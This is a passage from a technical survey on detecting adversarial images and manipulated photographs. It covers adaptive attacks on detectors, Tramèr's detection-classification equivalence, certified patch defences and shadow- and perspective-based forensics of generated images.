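Training on attacks made the verifier less accurate on ordinary images. It labelled 85.7% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier. This does not reduce the accuracy of the system's answers, which still come from the unchanged classifier.

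The lost accuracy still limits the detector. The classifier is right and the verifier wrong on at least 7.7% of clean images, so flagging every disagreement would exceed a 5% false alarm rate. The thresholds therefore have to let through some images that the verifier labels differently, and these can include altered images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also trained the verifier without the signatures, and detection improved. Under the PGD attack on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 79.1% to 83.2% and the bypass rate fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. The signatures mainly helped the verifier stay accurate on ordinary images. Training on attacks against the verifier made by far the biggest difference. In one comparison, leaving out this training lowered the AUROC from 81.7% to 1.0% and raised the bypass rate from 53.8% to 99.8%.

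### Familiar scores under direct attack

The same study attacked four simpler detectors on CIFAR-10, optimising each attack against the target detector's own score. Three of the detectors use scores from the section on unfamiliar inputs, one in simplified form.

| Detector | AUROC | Bypassed the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.1% | 57.2% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 3.0% | 98.0% |
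| Maximum softmax probability | 2.7% | 99.4% |
| Energy | 1.9% | 99.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 0.6% | 100.0% |

An AUROC near zero is much worse than chance. The detector based on maximum softmax probability scored an altered image as more suspicious than an ordinary one in fewer than 3 of every 100 pairs, because the attack had made the classifier more confident in the wrong label for altered images than it is in the right label for most ordinary ones. Reversing the detector to flag the most normal-looking images would not solve the problem, because an informed attacker could aim for a score in the middle.

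The verifier clearly improves on these detectors, but more than half of the altered images still got past it. *Learning to Verify* reports a stronger result on CIFAR-10 for only one detector, its own verifier without signatures.

### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector that reads a classifier's activations may stop working when engineers replace the classifier, because the new network represents images differently. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to reuse such a detector instead of training a new one.

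Their detector takes activations from four stages of the classifier and learns how the stages relate to one another in clean and altered images. To move it to a new classifier, they freeze the part that learned these relations and train only small components that translate the new network's activations into a form the frozen part can use. The old classifier must keep running alongside the new one as a reference, which adds computation for every image.

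They tested three network changes on three image collections. This evaluation was also adaptive, using four attacks that targeted the new classifier and the detector together, each with an L∞ budget of 8 levels.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Old detector reused without adaptation | 29.9% |
| New detector trained from scratch | 84.0% |
| Transferred detector | 87.7% |

The transferred detector did better than a new one on average, but not when only 1% of the training data was available for the new classifier. Its AUROC also overstates how well it would work in use, because at the study's fixed threshold it correctly labelled only 70.8% of inputs as clean or altered.

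Another reason for caution is that the detector did better against a longer attack, even though more steps should help an attacker evade it. The AUROC was 83.6% against the simplest attack, which changes the image in a single step, and 91.2% against an attack that takes 100 steps. The longer attack may have been optimized mostly to fool the classifier, in which case an attack that better balanced fooling the classifier with evading the detector could lower these figures. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also call for tests with stronger adaptive attacks and other kinds of change.

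The figures for this detector and the verifier are not comparable, even though both come from adaptive tests. The verifier's test counted only altered images that had fooled the classifier into assigning a label chosen in advance, while the transferred detector faced attacks that could aim for any wrong label.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

The AUROC for a fixed attack is an average over the images that attack produces. An informed attacker can instead search for an image that the detector misses.

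Suppose there are 1,000 ways to alter a photograph within the budget, all of which fool the classifier, and the detector flags 990 of them. An attacker who knows nothing about the detector and picks one at random gets caught 99% of the time, but one who can compute the detector's score can pick from the other ten and never get caught.

In general, let λ be the threshold at which the detector flags an image. The detector stops every informed attack on a photograph only if

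lowest S(x′) ≥ λ

where the lowest score is taken over all altered versions x′ that stay within the budget and fool the classifier. An ordinary photograph has an enormous number of altered versions, so a detector can flag nearly all of them and still fail this condition. A test with fixed attacks samples a few versions and says almost nothing about the lowest score.

Even an adaptive test gives only an upper limit on how well a detector performs. When particular attacks, with a particular amount of computation, fail to find a version of an image with a lower detector score, a better attack may still find one. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way to attack a detector often makes it seem much more robust than it is. A high bypass rate is therefore firmer evidence than a low one. These difficulties are also expected in theory, because detecting attacks is about as hard as classifying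 altered images correctly, as the next section explains.

### Where a fixed-attack detector still helps

Many attackers may not know which detector a system uses, or that it has one. Someone who runs a public attack program against a popular model is close to the unaware attacker in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Against that attacker, the detector that switches off random parts of the network caught 95% of the altered CIFAR-10 images, even when the attack was strong. Such a detector can be worth running if it takes little compute and its false alarm rate is low enough for the number of images it checks.

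A platform that installs a detector today can also run it on images from previous years, which nobody could have designed to evade that detector. Some may still get past it, since images that evade one detector often evade similar ones.

In tests by Kantaros and colleagues, a strong attack on an ImageNet image took more than 16 seconds on average, and an attack that also targeted the detector would take longer. They conclude that such attacks are hardly practical against real-time systems such as self-driving cars. This delay protects a live camera feed better than a website that accepts uploads, because an attacker can prepare an upload in advance.

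Fixed attacks are also a useful first test for new detectors. Carlini and Wagner argue that a detector that fails against an unaware attacker will also fail against an informed one, so researchers can reject it without designing an attack specifically for it. A detector that passes still needs to be tested against such an attack.

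## Why detecting an attack is about as hard as classifying correctly under it

Detecting an altered image is closely linked to classifying it correctly, even though a detector only has to flag the image as altered. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a detector that withstands every attack up to a distance ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands every attack up to ε/2. Robust classifiers have proved very hard to build, so the theorem gives a reason to doubt detectors that seem to solve the problem easily.

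The theorem treats a classifier and its detector as one system that either names a class or rejects the image. It compares two measures:

- Robust accuracy at ε applies to a classifier that cannot reject. It is the share of test images for which the classifier gives the right label to the original and to every altered version within ε.
- Robust accuracy with detection at ε applies to a system that can reject. It is the share of test images for which the system labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

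A system that rejects everything scores zero on the second measure, because that measure requires the system to label the originals. Both measures consider every altered version, so they show how a system performs against the best possible informed attacker.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a system has a robust accuracy with detection of 80% at ε. Tramèr's classifier uses this system without changing it. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, it follows three steps:

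1. Run the system on x̂. If the system names a class, return that class.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

The new classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 80% at ε/2. To see why, take an original photograph x from the 80% and an altered version x̂ at most ε/2 away.

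If the system accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ first. But by the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within ε of x, and the system's label for it is right too.

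Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 00000 and 1 as 11111. The receiver can detect up to four flipped bits, because only five flips turn one codeword into the other. It can correct up to two flips by choosing the nearer codeword, such as reading 01100 as 00000. The code therefore detects twice as many errors as it corrects. In Tramèr's theorem, ordinary photographs correspond to the codewords and the attacker's changes to the flipped bits.

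### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a system that is robust with detection at ε. The system classifies x̂, searches all images within ε/2 of it, and rejects x̂ if any of them gets a different label.

Suppose an attacker changes a photograph x by up to ε, and the classifier mislabels the resulting image x̂. The image halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. If the classifier is robust to changes of up to ε/2 on x, it labels the halfway image correctly. A search of the images within ε/2 of x̂ therefore finds two different labels, and the system rejects x̂. The proof needs a halfway image, which exists for the L2 and L∞ distances but not for every distance.

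In this direction, the system also rejects ordinary photographs that have a differently labelled image nearby. These false alarms lower its accuracy on ordinary photographs to the classifier's robust accuracy.

### What 14 published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check the results of 14 published detectors. From each detector's results, he derived its robust accuracy with detection at ε, then compared that figure to the best robust accuracy then known for a classifier at ε/2. The detector's figure was higher in 12 of the 14 cases.

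For example, Miller and colleagues published a detector in 2019 and claimed that it had a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks of up to 2.9. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with a robust accuracy of 75% against attacks of up to 1.45, but the best known classifier achieved 30%.

Many papers report only error rates, from which Tramèr calculated a lower bound:

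robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (error rate on ordinary images + miss rate + false alarm rate)

A detector from Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had an error rate of 5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. At a false alarm rate of 20%, it missed 19% of L2 attacks of up to 4. These figures give an accuracy under attack of 1 − (5% + 19% + 20%) = 56%. The true value may be higher, because the formula counts an image twice if it suffers two kinds of error. The best classifier known achieved 10% at a distance of 2.

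The table adds four more detectors. One of them, from Roth and colleagues (2019), is one of the two whose results did not exceed the best classifier's.

| Detector | Images | Budget ε | Implied for the detector at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
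| Kimin Lee | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20 levels | 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10 levels | 76% | 30% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8 levels | 66% | 79% |

The theorem shows that, for each detector, either its designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification or their tests had missed stronger attacks. This does not prove that any of the detectors fails, but Tramèr finds the second explanation more plausible, and later attacks did break many of them. Designers had tested most of the 14 detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case.

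The comparison can also cast doubt on an adaptive test. Raghuram and colleagues' adaptive attacks on handwritten digits allowed L2 changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Changes that large can usually turn one digit into another, so no detector could achieve the 74% that their results implied.

Results for certified defences fit the theorem closely, and because their robust accuracy is proven, weak attacks cannot have inflated it. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in the comparison had a robust accuracy of 39% against L∞ changes of up to 4 levels, and a certified detector had 37% at 8 levels. At twice those budgets, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. Tramèr cautions that the theorem is less informative for certified defences, because with unlimited computation one could certify any robust classifier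 by checking every altered image.

### Robust classification in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Their average robust accuracy against L∞ changes of up to 8 levels is 53.4%. The best reaches 75.28% and labels 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best classifier without protection against such changes.

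Some of the old detection results still imply a better classifier than any of these 98. Kimin Lee's detector implies a robust accuracy of 81% at 10 levels, but none of the 98 exceeds 75.28% even at 8, and a larger budget can only lower that accuracy. Another detector in the survey, from Ma and Liu (2019), implies 96% at 2 levels, but none of the 98 labels more than 95.3% of images correctly even without an attack. RobustBench's L2 ranking uses a budget of only 0.5, so we can't tell from it whether classifiers have matched Miller's or Raghuram's results.

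A classifier that never rejects an input still counts as a system with detection, so a new detector is useful only if it beats the 75.28% that the best classifier already reaches at 8 levels. If it also beats the best classifiers at 4 levels, the theorem gives a reason to look for stronger attacks.

This classifier labels 93.6% of ordinary images correctly but is robust on only 75.28%. A detector built from it for changes of up to 16 levels would therefore reject at least 18% of ordinary images, even with unlimited computation.

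### Could more computation help?

Nobody can carry out the search in Tramèr's classifier exactly. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can change by at most 4 levels, each has up to nine possible settings, which gives up to about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. Optimisation methods can find some accepted images faster, but they aren't guaranteed to find one whenever one exists.

Tramèr argues that the robust classifier implied by a detector would be surprising even though it is extremely slow, because building it takes no more training data than the detector did, and robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computation. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a simple artificial task, robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on its training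 images, so the difficulty lies in new images.

Croce and colleagues tested defences that do extra computation on each image. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) note in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* that none of these defences improved on ordinary robust classifiers in adaptive tests. This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that a classifier far better than any known one would be almost as surprising if it were slow as if it were fast. However, the defences used far less computation than Tramèr's search would need.

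Because the search is slow, only some results carry over from classifiers to detectors. If a robust classifier needs a certain amount of data for some task, a robust detector at twice the distance needs at least as much. But if a robust classifier exists and is just too hard to compute, a fast robust detector may still be possible.

### Patches and masks

The theorem does not cover patch attacks, in which the attacker can change everything inside one small region, for example with a sticker on a road sign. The usual measure of a patch is its size, which does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose one change alters a 10-by-10-pixel square in the top left corner of a photograph, and a second alters a square of the same size in the bottom right. Each fits in a patch of size 10, but a patch that covers both must span the whole photograph. The image x′ in Tramèr's proof may therefore lie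 outside the range of attacks that the detector withstands.

The triangle inequality holds again if we define the distance between two images as the number of patches by which they differ, not the size of those patches. If image A differs from B by one patch, and B differs from C by one patch, then A and C differ by at most two. A detector that withstands any two patches of a given size would therefore yield a classifier that withstands any one patch of that size, though the classifier would again need a slow search.

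Detection can also be both practical and provable against patches. *MRCert* (2026) describes a method that uses a set of masks chosen so that any patch up to a certain size fits entirely under at least one of them. The detector classifies the image without a mask, then under each mask, and raises a warning if any labels differ.

The guarantee applies to every photograph that the classifier labels correctly under each mask when there is no patch. Wherever an attacker places a patch on such a photograph, one of the masks hides it completely. The masked image is then identical to the clean photograph under the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the patch has made the classifier mislabel the unmasked image, the two labels differ and the detector raises a warning. Even an attacker who knows every detail of the detector can't prevent this, because nothing under the mask reaches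 the classifier.

The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than the masks allow for or if the attacker uses several patches that no single mask can cover. Researchers can count how many clean test photographs meet the guarantee's condition, but a deployed system that receives a patched image has no clean copy to check. The detector can also raise false alarms, for example when a mask hides the only animal in the picture.

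*PatchGuard++* (2021) masks the classifier's features instead of the pixels, so the network has to compute the features only once. Each feature depends on a limited area of the image, r pixels wide, and neighbouring features are s pixels apart. To cover a patch p pixels wide, the mask needs a width of

w = (p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

features. With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, the mask is 6 features wide.

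Recovering the right label is harder than detecting the patch, because the defender sees several labels and doesn't know which mask hid the patch. *PatchGuard* (2020) masks an area that contributes unusually strong evidence for one class, so a patch strong enough to change the label also triggers the mask.

PatchCleanser, a later method, masks the pixels before they reach the network, so it works with any type of classifier, as *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) points out. When a mask changes the label, PatchCleanser adds every possible second mask in turn and accepts the new label only if none of them changes it. If the first mask covers the patch, the label stays correct under every second mask. If it doesn't, one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label, so PatchCleanser rejects the wrong one.

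This proof requires the classifier to label the clean photograph correctly under every pair of masks, whereas detection requires it only under single masks. The proof also takes more computation, because 36 masks form 630 pairs.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masking, with masks that cover every possible patch position several times. On three image collections, the share of images with a guaranteed correct label was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than with PatchCleanser, and accuracy on clean images was nearly the same as for an undefended classifier. These figures are for recovered labels, so they don't measure how many attacks a detector would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm.

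### Refusing arbitrary inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the limit on the attacker. The test inputs can be anything, but the system may refuse to classify some of them after seeing the whole unlabelled batch.

An attacker who finds one photograph that the classifier mislabels can submit thousands of near-copies of it. Each copy may look ordinary on its own, so a detector can recognize the attack only from the unusual number of similar images in a batch.

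Their algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs not yet rejected. "Many" means more than a chosen share q of the whole batch.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such classifier exists.

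Goldwasser and colleagues assume that some classifier of this type is always right. This perfect classifier agrees with h on the training examples, so the algorithm could pick it in step 2 and would not stop while h still misclassified more than a share q of the batch. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so with enough training examples it will rarely reject new inputs from the same distribution.

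For two classes, n labelled training examples and n test inputs, they prove that the share of test inputs the system misreads and the share of ordinary inputs it rejects are both at most

√[(2d/n) log₂(2n)] + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible this type of classifier is. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the limit is about 6%. With d = 1 million, a limit of 5% would take about 29 billion training examples and as many test inputs, so the guarantee is of little practical use for large vision networks.

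They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes roughly four times as much data, compared with roughly twice as much in ordinary learning, where the test inputs come from the training distribution.

This result does not contradict the impossibility theorems of Fang and colleagues, which concern detectors that learn only from familiar examples. It also does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the system rejects, so the system may reject a whole batch if nothing in it resembles the training data.

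In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues made 3,000 copies of one misread image for each of eight letters, slightly changing a single pixel in each copy. They mixed the copies with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that judges each image separately, failed on the copies. A simple version of their approach trains a second classifier to tell the test batch from the training images and rejects whatever clearly belongs to the batch. It rejected mostly the copies and made few errors on the rest. This check could run on a website's daily uploads but not in a car, which can't wait to collect a batch of images.

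### Detecting a wrong answer or replacing it

Gluch and Goldwasser study a related choice between detection and mitigation. A trainer publishes a model, and an attacker with limited computing time and less data than the trainer submits inputs to it. A defender using detection must flag the inputs unless the model's answers are right. A defender using mitigation may use some fresh data to replace the model's answers, and must flag the inputs unless the new answers are right. Both must rarely flag ordinary inputs.

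For classification, they prove that a detector exists exactly when a mitigation method does. A detector becomes a mitigation method if the defender returns the model's answers along with the detector's flag. To turn a mitigation method into a detector, the defender compares the method's answers with the model's and flags the inputs if the two sets of answers differ too much. This works because each input has only one right label, so the model is wrong wherever it disagrees with a correct label from the method.

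Unlike Tramèr's construction, this one needs no long search and no limit on how much the attacker changes the input. However, a mitigation method may flag an input instead of answering, so the result does not turn a detector into a classifier that always answers correctly.

The argument fails for models that generate text or images, because two different answers can both be right. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming certain cryptographic tools are secure. Each question in the task has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher.

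A model trained on K examples can answer questions only up to about level K. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions, and after roughly √K rounds reaches a question the model cannot answer. Encryption hides the question's level, so a detector can't distinguish this question from an ordinary one. But a defender with about √K fresh examples (on the order of 100 when K is 10,000) can work out a valid answer.

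Vision-language models that generate free-form image descriptions also have many acceptable answers, so a defender can't assume that a differently worded description indicates an error. The task in the proof is artificial, though, and it is unknown whether detection and mitigation differ in difficulty in the same way for real image descriptions.

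## Checking a still image against geometry and light

A physical consistency check tests whether any scene could have produced an image, so it needs no examples of attacks or unfamiliar objects. The detectors in the previous sections compare the image with other images or measure how a network responds to it.

Because nobody can search every possible scene, an analyst picks one law, such as the rule that light travels in straight lines, and writes it as constraints on a few unknowns, such as the position of a lamp. Let θ be these unknowns, and let each measurement i in the image give a constraint gᵢ(θ) ≥ 0. The image passes if a single θ satisfies all the constraints.

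Measurements are never exact, so the check can let each constraint fall short by some slack sᵢ ≥ 0 and look for the θ that needs the least:

residual = lowest s₁ + … + s_m such that gᵢ(θ) ≥ −sᵢ for every i

The residual is the amount by which the image fails to satisfy the law, and the check flags the image if the residual exceeds a chosen tolerance. For laws that give equations instead of inequalities, the residual is usually a sum of squared errors.

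### Parallel lines and mirrors

A simple camera maps a point at (X, Y, Z), where Z is the distance in front of the camera, to the image position (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the focal length. Along a straight line in the scene, X, Y and Z change at constant rates a, b and c. Far along the line, the image position approaches (fa/c, fb/c), which depends only on the line's direction. In the image, parallel lines that recede from the camera therefore converge on the same point, called their vanishing point.

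Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, lists further consequences. If the edges of a box run parallel to the joints between floor tiles, both sets of lines share a vanishing point. Lines that run in different directions across the floor have different vanishing points, all on one straight line.

Here the unknown is the vanishing point v. If line i passes through the point pᵢ and has a perpendicular nᵢ of length 1, the constraint is

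nᵢ · (v − pᵢ) = 0

Two lines that are not parallel in the image always meet, so the test needs at least three lines. Suppose the lines are y = x, y = 10 − x and y = 6. The first two meet at (5, 5), and the third misses that point by 1. The point with the smallest sum of squared distances to all three lines is (5, 5.5). The squared distances are 0.125, 0.125 and 0.25, which add up to a residual of 0.5. Whether this counts as an error in drawing the lines or a violation of the geometric law depends on the tolerance chosen for the test.

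The same rule applies to reflections in a flat mirror. The line from any point to its reflection is perpendicular to the mirror, so all such lines are parallel in the scene and must share a vanishing point in the image. *Exposing photo manipulation with inconsistent reflections* uses this geometry to find reflections that a forger has inserted or altered.

These tests can be very sensitive to small errors. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* warns that when the lines are nearly parallel, a slight mistake in choosing points can move their intersection a long way. If two lines start 100 pixels apart and converge at an angle of 1 degree, they meet about 5,700 pixels away. An error of a tenth of a degree can move that point by more than 600 pixels. Lens distortion bends straight lines and causes similar errors unless the analyst corrects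 it first.

### Shading

Shading constrains the light itself. For a Lambertian surface, an ideal matte one, under a single distant light, the brightness of a point facing the light is

I = L · N + A

where N is the direction in which the surface faces, L points towards the light and has a length equal to its strength, and A is the background light. If the analyst knows N at several points, each one gives a linear equation in the unknowns L and A.

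In two dimensions, the three unknowns are the two components of the light vector L and the ambient term A. Suppose an evenly coloured object has a brightness of 0.50 where it faces (1, 0), 0.70 where it faces (0, 1) and 0.82 where it faces (0.6, 0.8). The only solution is L = (0.4, 0.6) and A = 0.1, so a fourth point facing (0.8, 0.6) should have a brightness of 0.78. If the image shows 0.60 there, no single distant light with constant ambient light could produce all four measurements.

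*Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022) uses a richer version with nine unknown coefficients, which can describe many distant lights at once. The equations are still linear, so nine or more suitable points are enough to estimate the lighting. An analyst can estimate it separately for two objects in the same image and compare the results. The main difficulty is finding the surface normal, N. It is easy to calculate for a sphere, but for most objects a single image shows it reliably only along the outline, and those points are enough to recover just five of the nine coefficients.

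The method also assumes a convex, evenly coloured surface. Exact shading models often fail on genuine photographs, and the next section explains why.

### From shadows to the light

A cast shadow constrains where the light can be, regardless of material. The line from a point in the shadow through the point that casts it leads to the light. A camera keeps straight lines straight, so the corresponding line in the image leads to the image of the light. This holds for any shape of object or ground, and for both a nearby lamp and the sun.

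*Photo Forensics* (Farid, 2015) gives the example of a photograph with an inserted car. The lines from the other shadows meet at one point, but those from the car's shadow miss it.

It is often unclear exactly which point cast which part of a shadow. Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013), in *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows*, therefore ask only for a range. Their method has five steps:

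1. The analyst marks a point in a cast shadow and two directions that safely enclose whatever could have cast it. The light's image position must lie in the wedge between them, which extends beyond the edge of the picture.
2. The analyst can also use attached shadows, where a surface curves away from the light and darkens. Each of these confines the light only to one side of a line.
3. A computer writes every boundary as a linear inequality, nᵢ · x − nᵢ · pᵢ ≥ −sᵢ, where x is the light's image position, and finds the x with the smallest total slack. This is a linear programme, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly.
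4. The computer repeats the calculation with every wedge and half-plane reversed, to allow for a light behind the camera.
5. If either calculation needs no slack, the shadows are consistent. If both need some, no single light explains them.

The fourth step is needed because a light behind the camera has a negative Z, which flips its image position. That position is still on the line through the shadow point and the object, but on the opposite side of the shadow point from the object.

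### Three shadows worked through

In this example, y increases upwards in the image. The object casting a shadow at (0, 0) lies between the directions (1, 1) and (1, 2) from the shadow. For a second shadow, at (10, 0), the directions are (−1, 1) and (−1, 2), and for a third, at (20, 0), they are the same as for the first. The table gives the resulting conditions on the light's position (x, y) in the image.

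| Shadow | Light in front of the camera | Light behind the camera |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x ≤ y ≤ 2x | 2x ≤ y ≤ x |
| (10, 0) | 10 − x ≤ y ≤ 20 − 2x | 20 − 2x ≤ y ≤ 10 − x |
| (20, 0) | x − 20 ≤ y ≤ 2x − 40 | 2x − 40 ≤ y ≤ x − 20 |

A light at (5, 7) is consistent with the first two shadows, since both allow any y between 5 and 10 at x = 5. So is every other point in the four-sided region with corners at (5, 5), (6.7, 6.7), (5, 10) and (3.3, 6.7).

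The third shadow rules out all of these solutions. If the light is in front of the camera, the third shadow requires x to be at least 20, but the second requires x to be at most 10. Reversing the wedges also gives no solution, because the first shadow then requires x to be at most 0 and the second requires it to be at least 10. If slack is the perpendicular distance to a boundary, the smallest total slack is about 14.9 in both calculations.

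Any two of these shadows are compatible with a single light. A light in front of the camera at (50, 55) fits the first and third, and a light behind the camera at (15, −7) fits the second and third. The picture would pass the check if any one of the three shadows were removed, so the contradiction shows that something is wrong but not which shadow is false.

When an image has many shadows, an analyst needs to know which ones conflict. Kee and colleagues' program starts with two randomly chosen constraints and adds others one at a time until no light position satisfies them all. It repeats this from different starting pairs and keeps the smallest conflicting set it finds. That set may not be unique, as in the example.

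### How many shadows it takes

One shadow proves very little, because a random light position will often be consistent with it. Kee and colleagues rendered a scene under 147 lights and tested how often a random position fit the constraints from shadows. The median probability was 73% with one constraint, 25% with three, 10% with five and 1% with twenty.

They then simulated about a million composites, in which some objects had different lighting from the rest. The lighting directions had to differ by this much before the method caught 80% of the fakes:

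| Constraints | Difference in lighting direction |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100° |
| 20 | 35° |
| 50 | 10° |

The method raised no false alarms on the consistent scenes, but those were computer-generated, with one light and no lens distortion. On a real photograph, the result also depends on the person who marks the shadows. Five people with some photo-editing experience learned the method in an hour and each analysed one forgery correctly, but one of them marked an invalid constraint, and they took 30 minutes on average. That may be fast enough for a newspaper or a court, but not for a system that must check every camera frame.

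Wide wedges protect against mistakes but make forgeries easier to miss. In one test picture, the forgers rotated an apple and left its shadow unchanged, but the apple's wedge was wide enough that the forgery went undetected.

In *Exposing Photo Manipulation From Shading and Shadows*, Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2014) later combined shading and shadows in a single linear programme for a distant light. This gives the analyst more constraints from the same picture.

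### Early image generators

These methods were designed for doctored photographs, but image generators raise the same issue because they produce pictures without an explicit model of the scene. In 2022, Farid tested DALL·E 2, OpenAI's generator at the time, on three kinds of picture:

- In 25 kitchens, the lines between the floor tiles met at the right vanishing points to within a few pixels, but the edges of the counter tops did not agree with them.
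- In 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement, no single light fitted all the shadows.
- In 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur at a mirror, all but three of the reflections were obviously disconnected from the scene. Two reflections that looked plausible also failed the geometric test.

Perspective and shadows were therefore mostly right locally but not across the whole picture.

Lighting showed a similar pattern. Farid compared 50 generated garden spheres with 50 photographed ones, and the median lighting coefficients of the two groups agreed fairly well (R² = 0.80, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). He then compared spheres within the same generated picture, which should have been lit identically, and found an R² of only 0.54 to 0.69. The study had no matching photographs with several spheres, so we can't tell how much of this disagreement would also appear in real scenes.

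In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) automated the search for such errors. They trained an ordinary classifier to tell generated images from real ones by their pixels, then kept the test images that it misclassified or classified with low confidence. Later results were therefore less likely to be explained by traces in the texture. They also trained three classifiers without pixel input. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight lines in the image, and the third only an estimate of the perspective at each point.

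Across all the tests, these classifiers had AUROCs of 72% to 97%. On images where the pixel classifier did no better than chance, the best geometric classifier reached 82% for indoor scenes and 84% for outdoor ones. The classifiers had trained only on images from Kandinsky 3, but they also worked on images from DALL·E 3, Adobe Firefly and two other generators. They could detect DeepFloyd images only after training on them.

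A classifier can reach a high AUROC here even if every generated image is physically possible, because the generated images may contain fewer lines than typical photographs or show certain camera angles more often. Sarkar and colleagues also produced heat maps that highlighted real shadow and perspective errors, which suggests that the classifiers used some of these errors. But the heat maps cover only selected examples, so they do not show how many images contain such errors.

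### Newer generators

Farid thought larger models might eventually learn perspective, while Sarkar and colleagues suspected that more data would not be enough and that generators would need a different structure. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports both views.

The strongest sign of progress is that an image editor can often infer a shadow's direction from the rest of the scene. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, digitally removed an object's shadow from real photographs and had the editor FLUX.1-Kontext draw a new one, without specifying a direction. Annotators judged the direction correct in 85.9% of scenes. The editor also corrected 83.2% of shadows that pointed the wrong way. It apparently learned to do this from ordinary training on images.

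However, about one shadow in seven pointed the wrong way, and the test checked only rough direction. A shadow can correctly fall to the left and still be far enough off for the linear programme to reject it. This result therefore can't be compared directly with Farid's 25 failures out of 25, which came from an exact test.

Perspective errors also persist in generated images. *ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) shows buildings from DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 whose parallel edges do not converge on a single vanishing point. These examples do not establish how often such errors occur, and newer generators have since replaced all three models. *ImagenWorld* (2026), a broader human evaluation, reports that editing models sometimes neglect shadows and reflections.

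Mirrors still seem to be the hardest case. *MirrorVerse* (2025) shows an earlier method reflecting a slightly rotated chair as if it had been cut out and pasted onto the glass. Mai, Nguyen and colleagues still called accurate reflections a fundamental challenge for image generators in *PhysMirror* (July 2026). *Fill My Mirror* (2026) avoids much of the problem by calculating where the visible parts of the scene should appear in the mirror and letting the generator fill in only the rest. This approach beat ordinary editing and inpainting methods, which fits Sarkar and colleagues' view that generators need explicit geometry.

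No count like Farid's seems to exist for the leading generators of 2026. Without one, nobody can say what share of their images an exact vanishing-point or shadow test would catch. Detection rates from 2022 or 2023 may no longer apply.

### What a pass means

If an image passes, at least one scene fits the constraints the analyst tested. That scene might not be the one the image is said to show, and the image may still violate constraints the analyst didn't test.

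A computer-generated image with correct lighting passes every test in this section, as Kee and colleagues' simulated scenes did. A forger can also use the method as a guide. Kee and colleagues altered a robot's shadow in one test picture by moving it along the rays from the light, and the picture still passed even though the shadow had the wrong shape. An adversarial perturbation usually leaves lines and shadows where they were, so these checks will not detect it.

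The best-known photograph tested with this method shows an astronaut on the Moon in 1969. Conspiracy theorists have claimed that its shadows are impossible, but the method found a region of light positions consistent with all of them. This refutes the claim about the shadows but does not prove that the photograph is genuine.

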